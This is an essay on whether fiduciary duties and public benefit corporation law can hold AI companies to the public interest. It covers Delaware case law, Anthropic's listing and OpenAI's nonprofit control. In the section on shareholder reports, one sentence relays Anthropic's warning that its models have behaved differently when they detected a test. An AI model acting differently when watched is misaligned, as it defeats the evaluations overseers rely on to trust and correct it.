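# Can fiduciary duties keep AI companies working for the long-term public interest as they grow and raise capital?

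## What fiduciary duties are and why AI companies test them

A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty when using power on behalf of a person or purpose. A trustee owes one to the trust's beneficiaries, a lawyer to a client, and a company's directors to the company and its shareholders. American courts have treated directors as fiduciaries since the first half of the nineteenth century. The leading law today is that of Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated.

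AI companies test fiduciary law because several of them say they work for people who are neither their shareholders nor their customers, in some cases for all of humanity. Directors of an ordinary company owe those people no fiduciary duty. Some AI developers have therefore rewritten the duty, or moved the power to choose directors away from investors, while asking investors for very large sums. Judging whether this can work requires knowing what directors' ordinary duties are, and they are less demanding than popular accounts suggest.

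### Who runs a company

Shareholders put up money, elect the directors and vote on a few large matters such as mergers, but they do not manage the company. Delaware's corporation statute places the business under the direction of the board, which appoints officers such as the chief executive to run it from day to day. The officers direct the staff, who have no vote unless they own shares. Officers owe the same two basic duties as directors. Delaware's specialist business court, the Court of Chancery, noted in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* that officers must also obey the board because they are its agents (Laster, 2024).

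A shareholder can control a company without owning most of its equity. Mark Zuckerberg held 13.6 percent of Meta's equity but had majority control because insiders' shares carry ten votes each. A controlling shareholder can owe fiduciary duties to minority shareholders. Most of the special governance designs at AI companies rely on a similar split between control and profit, but for a different purpose.

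### Care, loyalty and the business judgment rule

The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide. A housing cooperative board member who signs a contract for a new roof without reading the bids has been careless, even if she gains nothing by it. A Delaware court, however, would find that a company director had breached the duty only if the director was grossly negligent, which is much worse than an ordinary mistake.

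The duty of loyalty concerns whose interest a decision serves. If the same board member reads every bid and then hires her brother's firm at twice the going price, she breaches her duty of loyalty even though she took enough care. *The Punctilio of Humanity* (Latsonas, 2026) uses a famous New York partnership case, *Meinhard v. Salmon*. Two men had a joint venture in a leased building. As the lease ran out, the landlord offered one of them a better deal, and he took it without telling his partner. The court held that he had breached his duty because the opportunity had come to him through the partnership.

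The business judgment rule makes it hard to hold directors liable under these duties, because courts do not second-guess informed, good-faith decisions by directors without a conflict of interest. In *Revlon, Inc. v. MacAndrews & Forbes Holdings*, the Delaware Supreme Court described the rule as a presumption that directors acted "on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief" that they were serving the company (Moore, 1986). If a café chain's board studies a new town, opens a branch there and loses the money, a shareholder who sues will almost certainly fail, because judges do not hold directors liable just because an honest decision turned out badly.

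Courts review directors' decisions more closely when the directors have something to gain. A board that defends itself against a takeover must show that it saw a real threat and responded reasonably, and directors who stand on both sides of a deal must usually prove that the deal was entirely fair. Laster distinguishes the standard of conduct, which is what directors ought to do, from the standard of review, which is how closely a judge will check what they did, so a duty can demand a lot of directors and still almost never lead to liability.

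### Whom the duties serve

Delaware law usually follows some form of shareholder primacy, the view that directors should run a company for the benefit of its shareholders and may help others only as a means to that end. Delaware courts apply this view most strictly when a company is for sale.

In 1985 Pantry Pride, a smaller and heavily indebted company, tried to buy the cosmetics maker Revlon. Revlon's board first adopted a "poison pill", a device that makes a takeover ruinously expensive unless the board agrees to it. The Delaware Supreme Court accepted this defence because the opening price of about $45 a share was too low and the pill helped push later bids up to $58. But it objected to the board's later deal with a friendlier buyer, Forstmann Little, which included an option to buy two divisions for $100 million to $175 million less than Revlon's own bankers had said they were worth.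 The board had agreed to the deal partly because Forstmann promised to support the price of notes whose holders were threatening to sue. Once the company was for sale, Moore wrote, the directors had turned from "defenders of the corporate bastion to auctioneers", and they could not put noteholders ahead of the price for shareholders. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2022, updated June 2026) describes the present rule as a duty to take reasonable steps to get the best available price, and as an application of directors' ordinary duties to a sale.

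The question arose at craigslist, a classified-advertising site that nobody was selling. It charged for job advertisements in some cities and for New York apartment listings, and gave nearly everything else away. In 2004 eBay bought 28.4 percent of the company. When eBay launched a competing site three years later, craigslist's two controlling shareholders, Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster, adopted a poison pill and issued new shares that cut eBay's stake to 24.9 percent, just under the level it needed to elect a director by itself. They said the pill would protect the site's public-service culture after their deaths. In *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, the judge (Chandler, 2010) held that directors of a for-profit company must promote its value for shareholders, writing that the "'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that", and cancelled both measures.

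The order was narrower than people often suggest when they cite the case as proof that directors must maximise profit. Chandler applied the stricter test for takeover defences, and found as a fact that the two men had acted to punish eBay. The judgment did not require craigslist to sell more advertising. Chandler also remarked that nobody could have objected if the pair had been the only shareholders affected. Their position changed because they had taken millions of dollars from an outside investor, and every AI company that raises capital does the same.

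*McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* tested whether directors' duty to shareholders could indirectly protect the rest of society. James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, argued that most investors own shares in many companies, so their wealth depends on the whole economy. He concluded that directors should avoid profits that come from damaging the economy, for example from a product that harms teenagers' mental health. Laster dismissed the claim because directors owe their duty to shareholders as investors in that one company, whatever else they own. The judge added that founders who like McRitchie's idea can write it into their company's charter. AI companies have used this freedom to change directors' duties by charter.

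### How much room directors have to spend on safety

None of this stops a board from spending heavily on safety. Chandler explained that under the business judgment rule, courts will not question rational judgments that charitable gifts, higher wages or a particular culture will eventually help shareholders. An AI company's board could easily justify holding back a model for three months of extra testing, because a serious accident could bring lawsuits, drive away customers and staff, and invite regulation. If the directors have looked into the matter and have no personal stake in the delay, a judge will almost certainly let the decision stand.

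There is some dispute about how far this freedom extends. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) accepts the result in *McRitchie* but criticises Laster's insistence on the single company. The article points out that boards already cater to diversified investors when they adopt standard governance rules or avoid becoming conglomerates. On this view, directors may choose to avoid harming outsiders, and shareholders decide through their votes whether directors have gone too far. That seems to describe what happens in practice. Directors would still be unwise to announce that a safety programme will never benefit shareholders, since Newmark and Buckmaster took roughly that position.

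The same rule protects a board that cuts testing to launch sooner. McRitchie's complaint compared the $5 billion that Meta's board cited as safety spending with the $44 billion the company spent buying back its own shares in 2021, but the comparison did not help the case. Directors may not knowingly break the law for profit, and they have a separate duty to watch for serious risks. Beyond these limits, the ordinary duties do little to prevent a board from prioritizing safety or to require it to. For an AI company, the more pressing worry may be that investors can replace cautious directors at the next election.

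Some countries define a company's interest more broadly. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares four versions of directors' duty in common-law countries, from shareholder primacy to a model that values other groups in their own right, and discusses the United Kingdom, Canada, New Zealand and India. India's Companies Act of 2013 tells directors to act in the best interests of the company, its employees, the shareholders and the community, and for the protection of the environment. An Indian board can therefore help those groups without having to justify it in terms of shareholder value, as a Delaware board must. But the article finds that employees have an exceptionally limited ability to enforce the duty in court, even where the statute mentions them.

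### The sale of Twitter

Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022 shows how fiduciary duties can limit directors' choices. That April, Musk offered $54.20 a share, about 38 percent above the price before news of his interest came out. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used the episode in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) to explain why a company might want a different kind of charter. Even if the directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to police the public square, Gadinis said, the offer was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth that refusing it would have breached their fiduciary duties.

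That overstates Delaware law. The duty to seek the best price, which Gadinis seems to have in mind, applies once directors have decided to sell, and the company was not yet up for sale. The board had also adopted a poison pill that took effect if anyone bought 15 percent without its approval. Bebchuk, Kastiel and Toniolo (2023), in *How Twitter Pushed Stakeholders under the Bus*, argue that until the directors signed an agreement they could block Musk on the ground that the price was inadequate or the bid threatened the company's culture. Gordon (2022), in *The Twitter Board Bears Personal Responsibility for a Bad Outcome*, wrote within days of the signing that the board was under "no legal compulsion" to accept and that its position was unassailable until the 2024 shareholders' meeting. Gordon thought it should at least have demanded specific agreements about how Musk would manage the site.

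Gadinis's reading is still partly right. If advisers valued Twitter well below the offer, the directors could hardly have called the price inadequate. They would have had to argue that they were protecting Twitter's culture, a defence the Delaware courts have accepted only once, in a case about the publisher of *Time* magazine. Chandler described that acceptance as "a muted embrace". A board that rejected the offer only because the buyer would be bad for public debate would have been legally vulnerable. It would have been much safer arguing that advertisers and users would leave, and that an independent Twitter would be worth more in a few years. So the directors could weigh the public's interest, provided they could honestly connect it to the shareholders'.

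Twitter's own account, in that July's proxy statement to shareholders, suggests that the board faced pressures other than legal compulsion. Large institutional investors complained of past poor execution and urged the board to take the bid seriously. Musk called the price "best and final" and threatened to go straight to the shareholders. The directors worried that he might then make an offer with no contractual commitment to $54.20, and opened talks mainly to make the deal more certain. They signed on April 25, and shareholders later approved the sale with 98.6 percent in favour.

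The directors and executives also had money at stake. Bebchuk and colleagues calculate that the sale brought the four top executives about $215 million and the outside directors about $93 million, while shareholders other than Musk gained $10.3 billion over the earlier market price. About a week after the sale closed, Musk dismissed roughly half of the 7,500 staff. Paying $50,000 to each of the 3,700 people dismissed would have cost 1.8 percent of those shareholders' gain, but the board had not negotiated any such payment. A lawyers' commentary on JD Supra replied that this was unsurprising, because Delaware limits how far directors can weigh the interests of groups other than shareholders. But those limits left room for a modest payment.

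### The case for redesigning the duties

The argument for giving AI companies different fiduciary duties from other companies starts with the harm their models can do to people who have no contract with them and so never had a chance to bargain for precautions. A model could, for example, help someone design a pathogen or break into a hospital's computers. The strongest objection is that cars, drugs and chemical plants also hurt strangers, and societies have dealt with those harms through regulation and lawsuits without changing directors' duties.

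Most of the harm also falls on people other than investors. Laster gives the textbook example of a factory that switches to a cheaper and dirtier process. Its owners keep the whole saving but share the pollution with everyone else in the area. Limited liability protects investors further, because a shareholder can lose no more than the shares are worth. But as McRitchie pointed out, large investors own a slice of the entire economy, so a disaster big enough to damage it would hurt them too.

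Lawmakers could narrow the gap by forbidding or taxing harmful acts. Laster thinks this is the right approach, calling state corporate law "a poor vehicle for addressing externalities" (costs that fall on outsiders). Yet AI developers keep facing decisions that lawmakers and contract drafters did not foresee, such as whether one odd test result justifies another month's delay. A sceptic can answer that lawmakers need not foresee these decisions, since liability for damage, or a regulator with power to stop a release, would also cover unforeseen cases.

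It is still unclear whether a fiduciary duty can guide these decisions, and much of the case for using one depends on the answer. Fiduciary law is a natural candidate because it exists for situations in which nobody can write the instructions in advance. The objection is that a duty to everyone has no obvious person to enforce it and can justify nearly any decision. Latsonas doubts that OpenAI's professed duty to humanity can "constrain, discipline, or bind at all". Bebchuk and colleagues would rely on regulation instead, because directors have incentives to favour shareholders and themselves. The Twitter sale is also evidence that a duty can't guide decisions, at least when it merely permits directors to consider others. A redesign would probably have to give somebody standing (the legal right to bring a claim to court) or let somebody other than investors choose the directors.

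The best-known American AI developers differ in legal form. OpenAI is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public benefit named in its charter. A nonprofit appoints and removes those directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and a trust holds special rights to elect its directors. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, a conventional for-profit corporation. xAI started as a public benefit corporation, gave up that status, and now belongs to SpaceX, another conventional corporation.

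## Public benefit corporations: a duty to balance profit and public benefit

A public benefit corporation (PBC), the legal form of both OpenAI and Anthropic, can sell shares, pay dividends and list on a stock exchange like any other company. Delaware created the form in 2013. Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* counts nearly two dozen PBCs that trade publicly or plan to soon, and all are much smaller than Anthropic and OpenAI.

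Public benefit corporation status gives directors who want to spend money on safety a stronger legal justification than they would have in an ordinary company. It does much less to make reluctant directors spend it, because the public cannot sue them and shareholders who sued would usually lose.

### What Delaware's statute requires

Delaware's General Corporation Law has eight sections on public benefit corporations, 361 to 368, and the rest of that law still applies to them. Under section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people "materially affected by the corporation's conduct", and the specific benefit named in the charter. The statute does not weight or rank these three factors, so a board could favour shareholders heavily in one decision and the public in the next.

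Directors have to consider the people materially affected by the company's conduct, even if the charter doesn't mention them. For an AI company, these could include users, workers whose jobs a model takes over, and patients in a hospital whose computers someone attacked with a model's help.

The same section then protects directors who have done the balancing, through what lawyers call a safe harbour. A director satisfies her fiduciary duties if she informed herself, had no conflict of interest, and did not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A plaintiff therefore can't win just by showing that most sensible people would have decided otherwise. The test closely resembles the business judgment rule, but the legislature has written it into the statute for balancing decisions.

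Under Section 365, directors also owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit. Anthropic's charter names humanity, but that does not give anyone the right to sue the directors as a trust's beneficiary can sue a careless trustee. The hospital in the example could sue the company for negligence, as it could sue any company that had injured it, but it could not sue the directors for balancing profit and public benefit poorly.

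Owning the company's shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in a balancing decision, unless it would in an ordinary company. A director with $1 billion in stock can therefore vote on a launch that may raise the share price and still count as disinterested. If she has no conflict, getting the balance wrong does not count as bad faith or disloyalty under the rules on directors' liability and on repaying their legal costs. Delaware lets a company's charter excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. In a PBC with this usual clause, an honest director who balances badly would pay no damages. Founders who want a stricter duty can write a charter that treats such failures as bad faith or disloyalty.

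### The report to shareholders

At least every two years, a PBC must send its shareholders a statement on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. Section 366 requires the statement to include the board's objectives, the standards the board chose for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and the board's own assessment of how well the company did. The charter or bylaws may require more frequent reports, publication, or an outside standard or certifier, but the statute does not.

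An AI company's board could satisfy section 366 by adopting the objective of publishing fifty safety papers, or by promising to release a model only after an outside laboratory has confirmed that it does not help amateurs make a pathogen. Only the second objective would be likely to embarrass the company if it rushed a launch. Experts told ABC News that the arrangements in Anthropic's filings leave the company wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it benefits society.

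A board can also report honestly every two years and still leave out problems it doesn't know about. Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor who commented on the Twitter sale, considers monitoring the weakest part of Anthropic's approach. Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, points to corporate scandals from Equity Funding in 1973 to FTX in 2022, in which insiders knew of the trouble well before outsiders did. Anthropic warns investors that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test, that its monitoring misses some deployments, and that it may lose visibility into its own processes as its model Claude writes most of its code.

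### Who can sue

Under Section 367, only shareholders who own at least 2 percent of the company's shares, alone or together, can sue to enforce the balancing duty. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the threshold is 2 percent or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. For any listed PBC worth more than $100 million, the threshold is therefore $2 million in shares.

Anthropic (2026) set a price of $83 a share for its stock-market debut on Nasdaq that November. At that price, the plaintiffs would need 24,097 shares to meet the $2 million minimum, which 2,410 people with ten shares each could do together. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, gives the company's value as $1.5 trillion. The 2 percent minimum for an unlisted company would be $30 billion at that valuation, so listing made the minimum stake about 15,000 times smaller. The statute measures the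 stake on the day the suit begins, so the number of shares needed depends on the market price that day. At $40 a share, the plaintiffs would need 50,000.

A pension fund or a well-funded campaign group could easily meet this threshold. Most such claims would be derivative suits, which shareholders bring on the company's behalf. The plaintiff in a derivative suit must have owned shares when the disputed conduct took place, so a campaign group could not buy shares in order to sue over a past decision. The plaintiff must also ask the board to act first, or explain why asking would be pointless, and any damages go to the company.

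Before 2020, the threshold covered only derivative suits, and section 367 was headed "Derivative suits" in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017). It now covers every type of action to enforce the duty to balance, so a shareholder cannot avoid it by calling the claim personal. The eight sections do not let customers, employees who do not own shares, or a regulator enforce the duty.

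### A delayed model and a released one

Suppose a listed PBC worth $1.5 trillion has trained a model that helps biologists design drugs. Late in testing, the model gives some testers useful advice about a dangerous virus. The board reads the results, consults two outside experts and delays the model's release for six months. The finance department estimates that the delay will cost $5 billion.

Shareholders with at least $2 million in stock could sue, claiming that the directors gave their financial interests too little weight. They would probably lose, because the directors were informed, none of them had a stake in a rival, and a sensible person could give up a third of 1 percent of the company's value to make an epidemic less likely. The smallest eligible plaintiff's share of the $5 billion would be about $6,700, so they would have little financial reason to sue, though lawyers hoping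 for a fee would have more.

An ordinary company's board would probably win too, by arguing that an accident could have cost shareholders more than the delay. A PBC's directors can skip that argument and write in the minutes that they expect shareholders never to recover the $5 billion, and that they are delaying anyway because of the danger to the public. Craigslist's controlling shareholders lost in court after taking a similar position about their site's culture. This freedom is the form's main legal advantage for a safety-minded board, though it matters only when caution costs shareholders money over the long run.

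The protection covers balancing decisions and little else. If the company had told investors that the launch was on schedule after the board had postponed it, people who bought shares in the meantime could sue under federal securities law, even if they held less than $2 million in stock. The safe harbour would not protect the company from those claims.

Now suppose a different board has the same model and the same test results. The company's safety staff object in writing to releasing the model. The directors read the objection, discuss it for an afternoon and vote to launch, because the model may speed up drug research and a competitor is about to release something similar.

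Someone who later falls ill cannot sue these directors for balancing profit and public benefit badly. She could sue the company for negligence, but would have to prove that the model contributed to her illness. The safety staff cannot sue the directors over the balancing either, unless they own enough shares. Shareholders who meet the threshold could argue that the board gave the public too little weight, but most would have no financial reason to do so unless an accident had already hurt the share price, and by then a court could not undo the release.

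Those shareholders would probably lose as well. Judges would ask whether the directors were informed, whether any of them had a conflict of interest, and whether any sensible person could have agreed with their decision. The staff's written objection would help the directors rather than the shareholders, because it would show that the directors knew about the risk when they voted. A sensible person could also have decided that a competitor's launch and the possibility of new drugs justified the risk.

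The shareholders would have a better chance if a director had a personal bonus tied to the launch date, or if nobody had shown the board the test results. They would also have a separate and stronger claim if the directors had knowingly broken the law. This example describes only a standard public benefit corporation, because OpenAI's charter has special terms for safety decisions.

There may also be no board decision to challenge. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus does not make clear who has the final say on releasing a powerful but possibly dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board. If a chief executive releases the model without a board decision, a lawsuit would have to challenge how well the directors supervised the company.

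### What courts have done with the duty

No court appears to have held directors liable for failing to balance profit and public benefit, or ordered a company to give more weight to its public benefit. Delaware judges have had few chances to do either. The leading case, *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*, dates only from July 2026.

It concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students and ran short of cash in early 2025. Two of its largest lenders offered $20 million in a deal that would also convert the company's debt to them into shares, raising their stake from around 25 percent to nearly 85 percent (*Delaware Chancery*, 2026). Shareholders sued, although they accepted that the committee of directors who reviewed the deal was independent and disinterested.

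In a sale of control like this, the directors of an ordinary Delaware company would have a *Revlon* duty to seek the best available price. The Court of Chancery held that this duty does not bind a PBC's directors. According to Greco and Guarnera's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026), the ruling was the first written decision to address PBC directors' duties in a change of control. Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the complaint because the plaintiffs had failed to overcome the safe harbour. The dismissal was with prejudice, so they cannot file the complaint again.

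The ruling is useful to a cautious AI company. A PBC's board could openly refuse a high offer from a buyer it considered reckless, for the public's sake, or accept a lower bid from a buyer it trusted. Twitter's directors would have had to connect such a refusal to their shareholders' interests.

But the court did not settle how closely judges should look at such decisions. Reed Smith's *Decision of First Impression* notes that the court suggested a modified test, "PBC enhanced scrutiny", without saying what the test would involve. The ruling also comes from a trial court, so the Delaware Supreme Court could overrule it.

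The plaintiffs in *Drakes Landing* were shareholders unhappy with a financing, so the case is evidence that the safe harbour protects directors from investors. No case has yet reached judgment in which a shareholder accused a PBC's board of sacrificing the public's interests for profit. The wording of section 365 applies equally to both kinds of claim, so there is little reason to expect such a shareholder to do better.

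### Could any decision breach the stated benefits?

A precise public benefit would make the duty easier to enforce, because a judge could compare the board's decision with a specific promise. The AI companies have chosen very broad public benefits.

In its 2021 charter, which Willison (2026) quotes from documents obtained from the State of Delaware, Anthropic promised to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions changed the ending, and the current one, in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), refers to "the long-term benefit of humanity". OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at most valuable work) benefits all of humanity. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began under a Nevada law whose standard purpose is to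 have a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole.

OpenAI's wording describes a result that may be years away, and a board could present almost any product as a step towards it, even though "ensure" and "all" make the wording sound the most demanding. Anthropic's wording is more about conduct, since "responsible" could in principle rule out a careless launch. The company's change from improving humanity to benefiting it in the long term probably made the promise harder to test, because a board can always claim that harm now will bring benefits later. Nevada's wording is the vaguest, but it comes with a requirement to assess the company's impact against an outside standard.

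Either releasing the drug-design model or delaying it would be consistent with any of these texts. Selling it to an army could be too, if the board believed that the army would protect people. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), Anthropic's founders believe that the company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. Someone who accepts that premise can defend a faster launch as a contribution to safety. The premise may well be true, but it makes the charter a poor guide to when the company should slow down.

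A decision to stop developing AI permanently and invest the money in office buildings would fit Anthropic's text badly, even though some people worried about AI would welcome it. A board that released a model it expected to kill thousands of people would fall outside the safe harbour, because no person of sound judgment would approve the release. Directors of an ordinary company would also be in serious trouble for that.

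Directors would most clearly breach the balancing duty by refusing to balance interests at all. A plaintiff would have a good case if the minutes showed that directors had declined to discuss anyone but shareholders. A competent lawyer can prevent this by adding the public benefit to the agenda, so in practice the duty mostly requires boards to go through a process. That may have some value, because directors who have to discuss a risk may take it more seriously, but it is much less than the stated public benefits seem to promise.

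### Adopting and dropping the form

A company becomes a PBC, or stops being one, by amending its charter or merging. Delaware at first required an existing company to get the approval of 90 percent of its shares to adopt the form, then lowered this to two-thirds in 2015. Dropping the form also took two-thirds. Shareholders who objected to adopting the form originally had appraisal rights, which let them ask a court to value their shares and have the company buy them out.

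In 2020 Delaware removed the special votes and the appraisal rights that went with them. The ordinary rule for charter amendments now applies, so the board proposes the change and holders of a majority of the voting shares approve it. This made it easier for existing companies to adopt the form, as Veeva Systems, a software company listed since 2013, did in 2021. The change also made the form easier to leave, but the charter can require a larger vote. A company that wants to keep its public benefit even if its investors change their minds would be wise to include that requirement.

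Founders who keep control matter a great deal under the default rule. Anthropic's co-founders hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, enough to approve an ordinary amendment by themselves. But the board would have to propose it first, and a trust elects most of the directors. Stokel-Walker writes that changing Anthropic's structure requires substantial agreement from several parties.

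Section 363, which used to require the special votes, now bars a nonprofit without shares from merging with a PBC. An AI nonprofit of that kind therefore cannot merge into a profit-making company, though it can still own shares in one.

xAI's departure attracted little attention at the time. Musk's company incorporated in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of the form. Nevada's corporate records show that it had given up the status by May 2024. The company made no public announcement, and the change became widely known only in August 2025. During the months around the switch, Musk was accusing OpenAI in court of abandoning its founding mission.

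Nevada's rules on benefit corporations, which follow model legislation that reformers promoted in many states, are in some ways stricter than Delaware's. A Nevada benefit corporation needs a two-thirds shareholder vote to drop the status, and it must report every year against a standard set by an outside body. If the company neglects its public benefit, shareholders and individual directors can sue, and the company's articles can extend that right to other people. Delaware's section 367 lists only shareholders as able to sue. A single director could therefore take a Nevada benefit corporation to court, which could matter a lot in a company whose shares belong mostly to insiders.

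Nevada's law, like Delaware's, does not let the general public sue. Nevada also protects directors from personal liability more generously than Delaware does, usually requiring proof of intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of the law. Its two-thirds vote requirement did not stop xAI from dropping its benefit corporation status. A supermajority requirement is a weak safeguard when a founder and a few allies hold most of the votes, and once a company drops the status, a dissenting director has no public benefit left to enforce.

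### Is permission enough?

Delaware's statute says directors "shall" balance profit and public benefit, yet supporters often describe the form as a permission. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says Delaware law "expressly permits" a PBC's directors to weigh other interests against those of shareholders. Supporters argue that permission matters because boards take legal advice long before anyone sues. Directors whose lawyers say they may put public safety first will probably do so more often than directors whose lawyers say they must find a financial reason. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* says *Drakes Landing* confirms that informed and disinterested boards should have "significant protection and flexibility".

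The form is also fairer to investors than a founder's private decision to forgo profit, which was the problem at craigslist. People who buy shares in a PBC know that directors may sometimes put other interests ahead of theirs, because the company must identify itself as a PBC in the heading of its charter, on any stock certificates, and in every notice of a shareholders' meeting.

Such openness might have made capital more expensive. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the balancing duty could lead some investors to discount the shares. Anthropic had expected to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each but sold 980 million at $83, so any discount was too small to keep the sale from exceeding expectations. This supports the view that a company can accept the duty and still raise very large sums. It would be less encouraging if investors paid so much because they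 expect the duty never to cost them anything.

In *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) argue that benefit corporations rely on statements of purpose, fiduciary duties and disclosure, which will do little to stop a company from using public benefit as a pretext for pursuing profit. When OpenAI was reportedly considering becoming a benefit corporation without nonprofit control, they called the status "a fig leaf". They see more promise in arrangements that change who chooses the directors.

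That criticism seems right about companies whose leaders have stopped caring about the mission. It is less convincing when leaders still care but face impatient shareholders, because the safe harbour was written for that situation. But a company can move from one situation to the other within ten years under the same charter.

Measurable goals would make the duty harder to evade. Section 366 already lets a company bind itself to outside certification. A company could also promise in its charter not to sell a model until an outside evaluator has reported to the board, or to devote a fixed share of its computing power to safety research. A judge or journalist could check such promises without deciding what is good for humanity. But AI changes quickly, and a test that is meaningful this year may be trivial in two. Companies may also focus on meeting the targets and neglect risks the targets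 leave out. A promise about procedure, such as waiting for an outside report, would probably stay useful longer than one about a particular test score.

Delaware could give more people standing to enforce the duty. It could let directors sue, as Nevada does, or give that right to the attorney general or an organisation named in the charter. McDonnell and Rozenshtein instead propose letting government, employees or AI safety organisations choose one or a few directors. These directors could object before a release, whereas a lawsuit would usually come too late to stop it.

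Letting everyone affected by an AI company sue its board could backfire. Patients waiting for a new drug and businesses that planned around a launch are materially affected by delays, so a cautious board might face more lawsuits than a reckless one. Wider standing would also achieve little unless the safe harbour changed, because the new plaintiffs would lose for the same reasons as existing ones. A modest reform would add a few narrow, checkable promises, give one named body the right to enforce them, and keep the safe harbour for everything else.

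## OpenAI: a company controlled by a nonprofit

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity, and a charity still appoints the directors of the company that makes ChatGPT. The charity's directors owe their duty to its purpose, do not answer to investors, and can replace the company's board. A public benefit corporation on its own has no such group. In 2023 the charity's directors dismissed the chief executive, but within five days he was set to return and most of them were set to leave. Two state attorneys general have since negotiated more detailed terms for the charity's control, but nine of the charity's eleven directors also sit on the company's board.

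### A duty to a purpose

A charity has no shareholders. Its directors owe duties of care and loyalty much like those of a company's directors, but they owe them to the organisation and its stated purpose. The directors of a cancer charity may not give its money to an opera house, even if every donor would approve. They may close a profitable clinic if they honestly conclude that it does patients more harm than good, whereas a company's directors would have to explain how the closure helped shareholders. Courts give charity directors much the same leeway as company directors, so the duty is better at keeping them from pursuing a different purpose than at making them pursue the charity's own purpose well.

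OpenAI, Inc. is a Delaware nonprofit corporation whose mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The OpenAI Charter, which is a 2018 statement of principles and not the legal document that creates the corporation, says, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." This describes the law loosely, because the directors owed their duty to the nonprofit and its mission, and the sentence gave no member of the public a right to sue.

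In its Charter, OpenAI also promises to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The directors of an ordinary company would struggle to justify that promise to shareholders, but it makes sense for a charity, because humanity may benefit just as much if someone else builds the technology.

### The capped-profit company of 2019

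According to FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a January 2026 ruling in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, OpenAI's founders worried by 2017 that AGI would need far more money than donors would give. In March 2019 the nonprofit announced OpenAI LP, a for-profit subsidiary that offered investors and employees a share of its profits up to a limit. The nonprofit's directors kept legal control through a management company that the nonprofit wholly owned, but the nonprofit moved all its employees, including everyone who could build a model, and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the subsidiary.

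When the staff moved to the company, its operating agreement extended the directors' duty to the mission to the company. In a letter to the attorneys general, Not For Private Gain (2025), a coalition of lawyers, campaigners and a former OpenAI employee, quoted the agreement's provision that the company's duty to the mission and the Charter would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". In 2019, Sam Altman, one of the founders, sent Musk a draft announcement which said investors were clear that they "should never expect a profit". OpenAI later advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

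These warnings helped protect the directors from investor lawsuits. Delaware lets the members of a partnership or limited liability company change its managers' duties by contract far more freely than a corporation's shareholders can change its directors' duties. Investors who had signed such an agreement could hardly sue the directors for putting the mission first.

The limits on profit were generous. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 for a return of up to $20 billion, $2 billion in 2021 for up to $12 billion, and $10 billion in 2023 for up to $60 billion. The three investments could return $92 billion in total, about seven times what Microsoft had put in. The $60 billion limit was due to rise by 20 percent a year from January 2025, which would double it in four years. An OpenAI witness put the company's overall cap "north of $250 billion", and the nonprofit would share only in profits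 above that amount. The cap would therefore have mattered only if OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in history, although its founders had that outcome in mind.

In February 2022, nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Altman shared a restructuring plan with Microsoft. One of the plan's objectives was to remove the nonprofit "from formal control", to reduce the risk of breaking the rule that a charity may not serve private interests.

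### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board had six members, including its chair, Greg Brockman, and OpenAI's chief executive, Altman. On November 17 the other four dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them, and removed Brockman from the board.

The directors' legal position was strong. Microsoft had committed $13 billion but had no board seat or vote. No investor could reverse the decision, and the directors did not have to give a reason for it.

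But investors and staff could threaten to leave the directors with an empty company. Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman, and offered jobs to their colleagues. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. Besides being loyal to Altman, many of them had money at stake, because his dismissal had put in doubt a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Microsoft also supplied the computing power for OpenAI's models and held licences to its technology. Some investors looked into suing the directors, but this was probably the weakest threat, given the terms the investors had signed.

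The staff letter accused the directors of telling managers that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Under charity law, that view could well be right. Directors who believed the company was making AGI more dangerous could properly have closed it, just as the cancer charity could close its clinic.

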